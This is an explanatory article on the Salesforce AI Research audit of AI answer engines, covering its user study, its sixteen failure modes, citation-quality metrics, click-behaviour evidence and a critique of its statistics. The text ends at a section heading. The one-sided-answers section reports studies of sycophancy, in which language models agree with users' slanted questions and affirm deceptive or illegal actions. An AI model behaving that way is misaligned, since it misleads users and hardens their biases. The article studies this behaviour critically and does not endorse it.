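# The Salesforce AI Research audit of AI answer engines: sixteen failure modes and how to test for them

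## What the audit is and what was reported in June 2026

An answer engine, also called a generative search engine, is a search tool that retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer citing them. In 2024 a team from Salesforce AI Research (the research group of the business software company Salesforce) and Pennsylvania State University audited the answer engines Perplexity, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and You.com's YouChat. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) reports the complaints of 21 people with technical expertise who used them. The team grouped these complaints into 16 recurring weaknesses, or failure modes, and turned part of that list into eight metrics that a computer can calculate. In June 2026 a public relations trade site published an article about the study that was right in outline but wrong in much of the detail.

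### How an answer engine works

A user types a question. A retrieval system, which can be an ordinary search engine, returns a handful of web pages that probably contain parts of the answer. The answer engine then assembles a prompt (the text a language model receives as input) containing the question, the content of the pages and an instruction to write a long, self-contained answer from them. The model writes the answer with citations, each linking one statement (a sentence or part of one) to a page that should support it. The interface displays the answer and a list of its sources, and clicking a citation opens the page.

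A reader can inspect the answer text, the citations, the sources and the interface. Venkit and colleagues sorted their 16 failure modes under these four headings, with four in each.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) opens with an example of a citation that doesn't support its sentence. Someone asks about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence of the answer credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet and cites a NASA page, but that page is about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, a different achievement. A reader who knows little about the telescope, as the person asking probably does, sees a NASA link and has no obvious reason to doubt the sentence.

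### Why retrieval should reduce invented claims

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That material can be noisy or out of date, and the model can also hallucinate, producing fluent statements that have no basis. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the design that answer engines share, is meant to address both problems by putting relevant documents into the prompt, so the model can draw on current text as well as its training. The model may still make things up, but a made-up claim should be easier to catch when it has a link the reader can check.

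The prompt instructs the model to use the pages but can't force it to. Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research in which models hallucinated even with authoritative sources in the prompt, and attempts to confine a model to the supplied documents had limited success. An answer can therefore mix facts from the pages with facts from the model's training, and the reader can't tell which are which.

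Models can also rely too much on the pages they retrieve. In ClashEval, a benchmark that Venkit and colleagues discuss, models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct prior knowledge more than 60% of the time. In a well-known case, Google's AI Overview treated sarcastic web content as fact and advised people to put glue on their pizza.

It isn't obvious in advance how much retrieval helps, so somebody has to open the cited pages and compare them with the answers.

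### The 2023 test of citation quality

Liu and colleagues at Stanford collected responses from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat between late February and late March 2023, and 34 human annotators took part in judging them. The researchers gave each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, how-to keywords, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Other queries came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For some of the Reddit queries, the researchers queried the engines the moment a new post appeared, so that no engine could find the original thread and copy its answers.

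They scored each response in two ways:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements about the world that their own citations fully support. The researchers were strict about which statements need a source. Their rule covers all of them, even "The Pope is Catholic."
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to.

Suppose an answer has three statements. The first has three citations, two of which support it, and the other two statements have none. Recall is 1/3 because citations support only one of the three statements. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three citations support their statement.

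An engine needs to do well on both recall and precision. If it cited every page on the internet after every sentence, its recall would be high but its precision would be very low.

Precision is (T_fs + T_ps) / N, where N is the number of citations in the response, T_fs is the number that fully support their statement, and T_ps is the number of partially supporting citations that qualify. A partially supporting citation qualifies only when the statement's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might credit cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, citing one page for heart health and another for cholesterol. Both citations count, since it would be odd to penalize an engine for combining two sources correctly.

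On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they belonged to. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news item from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reported this as 50% of "responses" lacking supportive citations. But the 51.5% figure is a share of sentences, and a single response can contain both supported and unsupported sentences.

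Precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. For anyone who relies on user ratings, this seems more worrying to me than either average.

The responses that annotators rated as more helpful were often the ones with inaccurate citations, so an answer that seems helpful may not have good citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because an engine that copies sentences from a page will usually cite that page correctly, but the copied sentences may not fit the question well.

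The annotators in this test opened the cited pages because that was their task. People looking for answers to their own questions may not, and the test couldn't show what they notice, trust or skip. The Salesforce study examined this.

### Which paper holds what

Pranav Narayanan Venkit, then at Penn State, led the study. The other four authors, Philippe Laban, Yilun Zhou, Yixin Mao and Chien-Sheng Wu, were at Salesforce AI Research. They posted the preprint on 15 October 2024. A conference version followed in June 2025 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, held that year in Athens. The conference paper, *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), has almost the same title as the preprint, but with "the" in place of "an" and "A Qualitative Understanding" added to the subtitle.

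*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) followed on 2 September 2025. It applies the same eight metrics to more systems, including deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long cited report. The conference version (2026) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

| | Preprint (October 2024) | FAccT paper (June 2025) | DeepTRACE (September 2025) |
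|---|---|---|---|
| User study | Yes | Yes | Builds on the earlier one |
| 16 failure modes, 16 recommendations | Yes | Yes | Builds on the earlier ones |
| Eight automatic metrics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores | Three answer engines | None | Answer engines and deep research agents |
| Date given for the state of the engines | August 2024 | October 2024 | 27 August 2025 |

The FAccT paper omits the scores. In it, Venkit and colleagues list a "usable evaluation benchmark" as something still to develop, although they had released one, Answer Engine Evaluation (AEE), with the preprint eight months earlier. The name still appears in the caption of a diagram in the FAccT appendix. The paper gives no reason for the cut. Either version can support a claim about what participants experienced, but a claim about the 2024 scores has to cite the preprint.

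The date given for the engines changed from August to October 2024 between the two versions. This probably doesn't reflect a new round of sessions, because both versions report the same participants and the same counts of sources and clicks. Either way, the study describes products from 2024.

The affiliations had changed by the time of *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which lists Venkit at Salesforce and Laban at Microsoft Research, part of the company that makes Copilot. It also adds a sixth author, Kung-Hsiang Huang of Salesforce.

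In the preprint, Venkit and colleagues call the service at bing.com/chat "Bing Copilot" when they describe the user study and "BingChat" when they report scores. You.com is a website, and YouChat (sometimes "You Chat") is the answer engine on it. Companies update these products often, so the Bing Chat that the Stanford team queried in March 2023 may have behaved quite differently from the one in the Salesforce study.

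### The article of June 2026

Everything PR News' *Salesforce Answer Engine Audit*, edited on 27 June 2026, presents the FAccT paper as a benchmark that every chief marketing officer should read. The article contains no new data. One copy is credited to the site's editorial team and another, Moraru's *Salesforce Answer Engine Audit*, to a growth strategist at the public relations agency 5WPR. Everything PR News' *The Five Answer Engines* promotes 5WPR's business of building brand presence in answer engines. This commercial connection doesn't by itself make the article wrong, but it is a reason to compare the article with the paper.

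Everything PR News's list of limitations matches the study poorly. It names seven and refers readers to the full paper for the other nine. Two of the seven match the study well: citations to pages that don't contain the claim, and answers that draw on very few sources. "Recency confusion" and "citation order misperception" are not among the 16 failure modes. The closest match to the first is one participant's remark that a source about Windows 10 looked outdated, which Venkit and colleagues file under distrust of source types. The article's list also omits a complaint that all 21 participants raised, that the answers lacked detail.

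Venkit and colleagues split the participants into three groups of seven, and each group used one answer engine plus Google. Everything PR News makes a more basic error here, reporting that each participant used all three answer engines. The article also claims that users preferred the more definite-sounding answer, whichever engine had the better citations. The study couldn't have shown that, because no participant compared two answer engines.

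The article's metrics also mix ones that resemble AEE's with ones AEE doesn't have. "Citation faithfulness" is close to AEE's citation accuracy metric. But AEE has no metric for whether a link works, how many different domains an answer draws on, or how completely it covers the question. The article also lists "confidence calibration," described as a match between an engine's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Computing that requires knowing which answers are correct, which AEE doesn't check. The eighth metric in the article's table is labeled only "Additional dimension."

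Everything PR News also makes smaller errors. It places all five authors at Salesforce and gives the wrong page numbers for the paper. It says DeepTRACE covers agents from Anthropic, but the systems in that paper come from OpenAI, You.com, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google.

These errors could spread further than those in an ordinary trade article. Everything PR News opens the article with the "AI buyer prompt" it is "built to answer," and the site describes its work as written for AI engines to cite. If an answer engine repeated the article's claim that users misjudge citation order and linked to the page, AEE would count the citation as accurate, because the page does contain the claim. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a later version of *DeepTRACE*. They evaluate sources, citations and the form of the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

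## Watching experts use the engines

Before designing any metrics, Venkit and colleagues watched experts use the answer engines. They chose experts because an expert can tell when an answer about their own field is wrong. All 16 failure modes come from these sessions, so it matters who took part and what they had to do.

### Who took part

The team recruited 24 people by email and through LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit, and gave each a $60 gift card. Three did a pilot, which the team used to refine the method and draft a codebook (a list of labels for marking up transcripts). The other 21 did the main study. Venkit and colleagues write in the preprint that participants had to have a PhD or be working toward one. The participant list for the main study has 12 doctoral students, four postdoctoral researchers, three research scientists, a program manager and a medical practitioner.

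Six of the 21 participants worked in human-computer interaction, five in healthcare and medicine, three in AI, and three in education and social sciences. The other four came from meteorology, transportation engineering, information science and public services. Including the pilot, the 24 participants were between 22 and 38 years old, with a mean age of 29.3, and 17 said they were familiar with answer engines.

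### The 90-minute session

Each participant met a researcher one-on-one on Google Meet, and the team recorded and transcribed the call with the participant's consent. The authors' institution has no institutional review board, the committee that usually approves research on people, so its ethics office reviewed the protocol instead. The session had three parts:

1. For 5 minutes, participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, their fields of expertise and their use of generative AI. They also supplied three or four technical questions from their own field.
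2. For 40 minutes, they worked through expertise queries, taken from those questions. They put each one to their assigned answer engine and to Google, and thought aloud as they read the results. The researchers encouraged them to explore in depth and to click on links. A query took 5 to 10 minutes, and participants got through six on average.
3. For the last 40 minutes, they did the same with debate queries.

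The team built the debate queries from each participant's opinions. They took socially and politically charged statements from ProCon, a debate website, and asked participants how far they agreed with each on a scale from 1 to 5. They dropped issues on which the participant was neutral, and for the rest wrote a query that either supported or opposed the participant's view. Someone who agreed that zoos should exist might get "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" The team alternated between the two kinds of query so that each participant saw answers on both sides of their opinions. The same query can match one person's view and oppose another's, so a difference in results between the two kinds is less likely to come from the topics.

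Anyone repeating the study would have to fill some gaps. The published questionnaire asks for at least three topics of expertise but has no item for the technical questions. Venkit and colleagues also don't say how they assigned people to engines. Three of the six human-computer interaction researchers used Perplexity, and none of the AI researchers used YouChat, so differences between engines could partly be due to differences between the people using them.

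The order of the searches is another problem. In the preprint, Venkit and colleagues describe participants using the answer engine first and Google second, so they had already read an answer before they searched Google. They might have opened fewer pages because they knew the answer, or more pages because they wanted to check it. A repeat of the study should reverse the order for half of the queries.

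### From transcripts to 16 failure modes

The researchers each coded the transcripts line by line, attaching a short label to each relevant passage. They based the labels on what participants said, an approach called constructivist grounded theory. They used Taguette, a tool for this kind of coding, to group the labeled passages into themes, which they refined into the 16 failure modes through discussion.

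The researchers report no measure of how often two coders gave the same passage the same label. This omission isn't unusual, because grounded theory treats coding as interpretation. But another team could reasonably identify 12 or 20 failure modes in the same transcripts instead of 16.

Each failure mode comes with a count, such as "19 of 21," of the participants who raised the problem. This count is a poor measure of how often the problem occurs. Someone who found one bad citation in a dozen answers counts the same as someone who found one in every answer, and a flaw that affects every answer could still get a low count if few participants noticed it.

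Counts out of 21 can also understate how common a complaint was. Thirteen of the 21 participants complained that engines list sources they never cite. But YouChat cited everything it listed, so only the 14 people using Perplexity or Copilot could have seen this in their own sessions. If all 13 complaints came from that group, nearly everyone in it complained. That is uncertain, though, because Venkit and colleagues illustrate the complaint with a quote from P12, whom the participant list gives as a YouChat user. They also quote P2, listed under Perplexity, praising a feature of Copilot. Either the list or the quotes have some wrong labels, so it isn't safe to break the counts down by engine.

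### What participants hovered over and clicked

The team also counted how many sources each engine listed and cited, how many the participant hovered over with the mouse, and how many they clicked. These are the averages per search:

| | Perplexity | Bing Copilot | YouChat | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources listed | 5.00 | 4.46 | 3.57 | Not reported |
| Sources cited | 2.58 | 2.80 | 3.57 | Does not apply |
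| Hovered over | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 11.81 |
| Clicked | 1.29 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 3.80 |

Across the three answer engines, answers listed an average of 4.31 sources and cited 3.0 of them. Perplexity listed five every time. That may reflect its page layout more than its retrieval, because a screenshot in the same paper shows Perplexity retrieving eight sources for one query.

Everyone hovered over at least six results in a Google search, but no one hovered over more than six sources on an answer engine. Venkit and colleagues conclude that answer engine users explore much less, and that they tend to click on a single source and trust the engine's selection.

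I think the hover counts support much less than this. A participant who hovered over every source in every answer would have averaged only 4.31. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that the short source lists probably explain some of the gap. Participants hovered over 42% of the listed sources on Perplexity, 47% on Copilot and 56% on YouChat, which doesn't look especially careless.

The click counts are better evidence, because participants left most of the listed sources unopened and could have clicked on more. But people usually have to open a page from Google's results to get a full answer, while an answer engine already gives them one, and they click sources to check it or read more. Answer engines are designed to reduce clicks, so the comparison with Google doesn't show whether people check enough.

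A comparison within the answer engines avoids both problems. When a debate query matched the participant's opinion, they hovered over 1.08 sources and clicked on 0.48. When it opposed their opinion, they hovered over 2.95 and clicked on 1.72. (These figures come from the table in the paper. The running text swaps the last two, which would mean that people clicked on more sources than they hovered over.)

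Participants opened more than three times as many sources when the question went against their opinions. I think this is the most useful behavioral result in the study. Nearly all participants complained that the engines tend to agree with the slant of the question, and the click counts suggest that people check least when they share that slant. But participants may have clicked because the opposing arguments were new to them, not because they doubted the answer. They had also just told a researcher their opinions and may have wanted to seem open-minded.

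### Why the p-values are too small

Venkit and colleagues compared Google with the answer engines using independent two-sample t-tests. The p-values are as low as 8.14 × 10⁻⁵³, for hovers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and a study of 21 people can't normally produce one that small.

The explanation seems to be that the team counted each search as a separate case. They don't give the sample sizes, but it's possible to work them out from the formula for the test:

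t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two means, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. For hovers on Google and Perplexity, the means are 11.81 and 2.12, and s is about 3.21. With 82 Google searches and 24 Perplexity searches, t is 13.0, matching the published value. The formula also reproduces the published values for the other engines, with 30 searches for Copilot and 28 for YouChat.

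The test assumes that the searches are independent, but they aren't. Some people click much more than others, so four searches by one person provide less information than one search each by four people. The searches also seem to come in pairs. Participants ran 82 searches on the three answer engines combined and 82 on Google, as you'd expect if they ran each query on both Google and an answer engine.

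Correcting this probably wouldn't overturn the result. If we keep the same means and standard deviations but count 21 people on Google and seven on Perplexity, t falls from 13 to about 7, and the p-value is still below one in a million. The difference in behavior is real for these participants, but the published p-values greatly exaggerate the evidence. A repeat should use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much each person and each query differs from the average.

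The counts may cover only part of the sessions, since 82 queries is about four per person and participants averaged six in the expertise half alone. For the debate queries, the published p-values fit about 25 matching and 22 opposing queries, or roughly one of each per person. Counting the same person more than once matters less there, but the sample is small for such an interesting result.

### What 21 experts can show

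A study like this is good at finding problems. If a meteorologist finds that the page cited in an answer about meteorology doesn't contain the claim, the problem exists, however few people took part. Having participants think aloud also reveals behavior that a click log wouldn't show, such as seeing a citation, assuming it's valid and moving on.

The study is much worse at measuring how common the problems are. The 21 participants weren't a random sample, and nobody was over 38. Even in a random sample of young researchers, a count of 12 of 21 would be consistent with anything from about a third to more than three quarters of that group. Experts asking about their own specialty may also find an answer shallow when it would satisfy a newcomer. Seven people per engine is also too few to rank the engines.

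Venkit and colleagues call their study's Western focus a significant limitation, since the engines were mostly built for US contexts and the people who answered the invitations reflect that. Answer engines also often use the searcher's location, so the findings may not apply in other regions, particularly the Global South. Another limitation they mention is that the products change frequently.

A researcher watched the participants, who had up to ten minutes per query and were encouraged to click on links. The paper doesn't discuss how these conditions may have affected their clicking. We need other studies to find out what people do without them.

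### How often ordinary users open the sources

Most of the good evidence is about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 different searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

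The 1% is an estimate because Pew's researchers couldn't see the clicks directly. They ran the same searches again in April and checked whether the next page each person visited matched a link. They collected only the first three sources in each summary, and most summaries cited three or more, so they would have missed some clicks. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary, which could have raised the estimate. The error would have to be very large for people to be checking sources habitually.

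Searches that trigger a summary also tend to be longer and are more often questions. The Pew team returned to this in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which used the kind of mixed-effects model that the Salesforce study lacked. For the model's baseline type of query, an AI Overview roughly halved the odds of clicking on a search result. The differences between people were even larger. A person whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking, which shows why searches by the same person shouldn't count as independent.

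An experiment can separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the query. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that triggered an Overview, people averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw it and 0.61 when the extension hid it. On searches that didn't trigger one, the groups barely differed. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that citations inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

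Participants in the Salesforce sessions averaged 3.80 clicks per Google search, about six times the 0.61 baseline. Every Google search in those sessions led to at least one click, while more than half of the searches in the hidden-Overview group led to none. The Salesforce participants were clearly not searching as people do at home, and their click counts on answer engines are probably too high as well.

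AI Overviews differ from the products in the audit because they appear without the user asking and leave the ordinary results just below. Google's AI Mode, a conversational search interface, is closer to an answer engine. Agarwal and Sen assigned a third group to AI Mode and counted 0.36 outside clicks per search session, compared with 0.52 per search for people using Google as usual. They treat this result as exploratory because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension.

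*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study closer to Salesforce's. Twelve undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT and Perplexity. Hover and click rates for sources were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students opened few sources even though their task was to evaluate accuracy.

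People do open cited sources in some settings. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed a late-2024 experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers. Some readers saw an AI answer, citing up to five of the newspaper's own articles, above the usual search results. In that group, the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher than in the group without AI answers, and the share followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 points lower. But these readers had come to a newspaper's website, presumably to read articles, so their clicks may have had little to do with checking the answer.

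Participants in a new study would also have more sources to hover over than those in 2024 did. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, found that the Overviews that cited anything cited 8.5 sources on average, about twice as many as the engines in the Salesforce sessions listed. Raw hover counts from a new study therefore wouldn't be comparable with the old ones, so it should also report the share of listed sources that participants hovered over.

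Counting clicks on citations also misses a lot of checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person and on how much they already trusted chatbots, with some always checking and others never. Those who checked hardly used the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. They ran their own searches or asked another AI system, and only asking another AI predicted more accurate answers. A repeat of the Salesforce study should therefore record the other tabs that participants open, or it will count people who check answers elsewhere as not checking.

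## Spotting failures in the answer text and its citations

Venkit and colleagues label each failure mode with a letter for the part of the product it affects, followed by a Roman numeral. (A.I is the first failure in the answer text, not the abbreviation AI.) Eight of the 16 concern the answer text or the citations, and a reader can check for each in a single answer.

### Too little detail (A.I, 21 of 21)

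Every participant complained that the answers were too general, for both expertise and debate queries. P10 said an answer was "too short and just summarizes everything a lot," and P2 wanted numbers to support the claims. Participants often went back to Google for the missing detail.

Venkit and colleagues blame a push for conciseness. Even if the prompt asks for a long answer, the result is short compared with the pages it draws on. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 140 words per answer when it could search the web, and Google's AI Overviews averaged 83. Answers that short can't include everything from several web pages, and figures, dates and conditions are easy to cut.

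To check an answer for missing detail, a tester can read the sentence that answers the question and ask how much, compared with what, and according to whom. The tester can then open the page that sentence cites. If the page has the missing detail, the model dropped it while summarizing. If not, the engine retrieved a weak source, and a longer answer wouldn't have helped.

### One-sided answers (A.II, 19 of 21)

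On debate queries, the engines often argued for whichever side the question favored. P4 said the answer was "just telling you, 'you're right.'" Engines can avoid this. Venkit and colleagues print a one-sided Perplexity answer next to a YouChat answer that acknowledges several perspectives.

The slant can come from the search results or from how the model summarizes them. A search for "Why should zoos exist?" may return mostly pages that defend zoos. Or the pages may cover both sides and the model may leave one out. P1 saw this second problem when the cited sources discussed "all the negatives and positives" but the answer didn't. Skimming the listed sources shows which happened.

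When a model leaves out one side of an issue, one likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with the user's apparent view. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, and even a small preference can add up because training applies it many times. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes an analysis of about 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred.

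Sycophancy persists in newer models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. But those responses were about people's behavior, and an engine that searches before it answers might do better.

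*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers gave search agents a hint about the answer, then let them search a collection with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Correct hints generally improved accuracy. With wrong hints, one agent opened less of the opposing evidence. When it did open some, it still adopted the hint 45% of the time, by a rough measure. The researchers caution that this could reflect sycophancy, confirmation bias or trust in the user.

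The simplest check is to ask a question and its reverse, such as "Why should zoos exist?" and "Why should zoos not exist?", in separate new chats with any memory feature turned off. Different arguments alone prove little, because the questions differ too. The more useful signs are whether either answer mentions that there is another side, and whether the two contradict each other on facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer or shorter. If it agrees with both suggestions, as it probably will, at least one answer is wrong.

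A neutral version of the question gives you a baseline for both answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) uses this method on a large scale, pairing questions such as "Can infants have juice?" with versions that ask whether it is safe and whether it is unsafe.

### The echo chamber experiments

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran two experiments on how people search for information about contested issues. In the first, 115 people in the US researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student loan forgiveness, then wrote a short essay. The researchers randomly gave each person a conventional search engine, a chatbot that answered from retrieved documents, or the same chatbot with citations. For each topic, all three systems searched the same 47 documents: 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and nine were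 neutral. The researchers prompted the chatbot to stay neutral.

They measured how far each person's queries leaned toward their existing view. The score is the percentage of queries that favored the view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone with three queries in favor and two against would score 20%. The average was 1.5% with conventional search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that had citations. People asked the chatbots more leading questions, and citations made no real difference. On average, participants clicked on fewer than one citation per session.

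Participants' stated attitudes barely changed, and the essays were about equally slanted in all three groups. But when participants then read one article supporting their side and one opposing it, the chatbot users showed a stronger preference for their own side. The gap in agreement was 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for people who had used conventional search.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people chatbots that were either neutral or deliberately slanted toward or against the user's view. The lean in people's queries rose to 42.9% with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the opposing one. This suggests a loop in which leading questions get agreeable answers, which encourage more leading questions. Participants noticed when a chatbot opposed their view, but they didn't rate the agreeing chatbot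 as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

There are reasons for caution about the second result. The researchers used chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group instead of randomly assigning people to neutral or slanted chatbots. They also slanted both the documents and the prompt, which probably made the bias stronger than in a product that nobody slanted on purpose.

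Venkit and colleagues cite this work as arguing that answer engines foster echo chambers, but its experiments support a narrower claim. In the group that used the neutral chatbot, which had balanced material, most of the lean came from the users' own questions. An engine that follows the slant of a question, as participants in the audit complained theirs did, would make this worse.

### Does a leading question deserve a balanced answer?

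The complaint behind A.II assumes that a question asking for one side should get an answer covering both, which is debatable. "Why should zoos exist?" asks for reasons in favor of zoos, and you'd expect a librarian to answer it with those reasons. A student preparing for a debate has a good reason to ask it, and so does someone who already knows the case against.

The zoo question is a request for only one side, and it contains no error for the engine to correct. By contrast, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", an example from *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), has a false premise that a good answer has to reject.

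Whether a one-sided answer to it counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term for changing a factual answer because of the user's opinion, which wouldn't cover a list of true points in favor of zoos. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition that requires no factual error and includes leading questions that hint at a position. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the line between sycophancy and personalization is unclear. According to *BASIL* (2025), a change in wording can give the model valid evidence, so a different answer may be a rational update.

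The objection is somewhat stronger because the researchers wrote the debate queries, so participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't chosen to ask. P2 complained that the engine is "going to think I have those opinions," a problem the researchers partly caused.

People outside a study often ask for one side without meaning to, and then treat the answer as the whole picture. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) provides the best evidence, from 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. The search terms people wrote tended to lean toward what they already believed, though the correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.34. In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had worded the search to confirm a belief, though some others may have done so without admitting or realizing it.

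The wording then affected what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad," and those who searched for the first phrase afterward viewed nuclear energy more favorably than those who searched for the second. The same happened with five other topics. In another experiment, students searched for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

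People also seem bad at noticing when a system agrees with them too much. Sharma and colleagues' participants didn't see much bias in the agreeing chatbot, and *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. In that research, people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain because of the one-sided selection of facts.

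Users may lose little when a chatbot gives a balanced answer. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people question a chatbot about age and mental abilities. The chatbot gave some people the most relevant answer and others a balanced answer of about the same length. People rated the two as similarly useful and relevant.

A general-purpose engine should probably give both sides even when the question asks for only one. Someone who wants one side can ask explicitly for, say, the best arguments in favor of zoos, but people who don't realize their question is one-sided have no reason to ask for the other side. An engine that gives only one side should at least make that clear.

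A brief mention of the other side may not be enough, though. In one of Leung and Urminsky's studies, people read ChatGPT answers that explicitly acknowledged the opposing view. Their beliefs still followed the query, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. An auditor should therefore look at how much space and evidence each side gets. (AEE's metric for one-sidedness doesn't, since a single opposing statement is enough to pass.)

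### Overconfident language (A.III, 16 of 21)

Participants said all three engines sounded certain even about matters of opinion. P4 called this the "God Voice." P3 felt convinced before looking at the source, then found that the source was bad.

A model seems to write less tentatively when it can search the web. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same queries with and without web search and counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps." These made up 2.5% of all words without search and 1.5% with it. In Google's AI Overviews they made up 1.0%, but Google uses a different model, so search may not explain the lower share.

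Huang and colleagues describe this as a loss of hedging that preserves confident language. But their own table shows words of certainty falling too, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews. The answers have fewer markers of both doubt and certainty, so they don't seem to have become more emphatic. But the flat statements that remain can sound very confident when a link follows them.

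This isn't always a fault. Many of these queries were simple and factual, and a model that has just looked up a date has less reason to write "perhaps." It is a fault when the answer states a claim with more certainty than its source does. To check, a reader can find the passage behind the most important claim and look for words like "may" or "suggests," or for limits such as "in mice" or "in one small trial." If the answer leaves these out, it is overconfident, even if it never says "definitely."

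### Simplistic writing (A.IV, 14 of 21)

P13 found the answers "kind of childish," and P2 compared one to a fifth grader's work. Venkit and colleagues interpret these comments as signs of a lack of critical analysis. They also include P1's description of the engine as a "people pleaser" in this category, although it fits one-sided answers better.

Reading level probably isn't the problem. Huang and colleagues applied the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates a US school grade from word and sentence length. GPT-4o-mini with search scored 12.8 and AI Overviews scored 11.7, around the end of high school. These answers are newer and come from different products than the audited ones, but they show that a text can use long words and still contain little thought.

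The task itself is a more likely cause. The model has to summarize several pages with no information about the reader, and it can do that by listing one point from each page without assessing which page is more convincing. Experts would quickly notice this in answers about their own field.

To check for analysis, a reader can mark each sentence that does more than report, such as one that compares two sources, explains why they disagree or states which has better evidence. The reader can then cross out any that would fit almost any topic, such as "there are many factors to consider." The marked sentences that remain show how much analysis the answer contains. An answer with plenty of numbers can pass the check for detail but fail this one if it never weighs them.

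### Three citation problems in one short answer

The citation failures are easier to confuse, because a true statement can have any of them. Suppose someone asks, "Why should towns turn off street lights at midnight?" The engine lists two sources, a report by the council of an invented town called Elmford and a page by a wildlife charity, and writes three statements:

| Statement | Page cited | What the two pages contain |
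|---|---|---|
| Elmford's lighting bill fell by 20%. | Wildlife charity | Only the council report has this figure |
| Burglaries in Elmford did not rise. | Council report | The report confirms this, but adds that road accidents after midnight increased |
| Darker streets help moths feed. | None | The charity's page explains this |

All three statements are true. The statement about the lighting bill has the wrong citation, which is misattribution. The burglary statement has a correct citation, but the answer leaves out the accidents, which is cherry-picking. A listed source supports the statement about moths, but the answer doesn't cite it there. A reader who only looks for links would trust the moth statement least, even though the missing link is its only fault.

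### Misattribution (C.I, 21 of 21)

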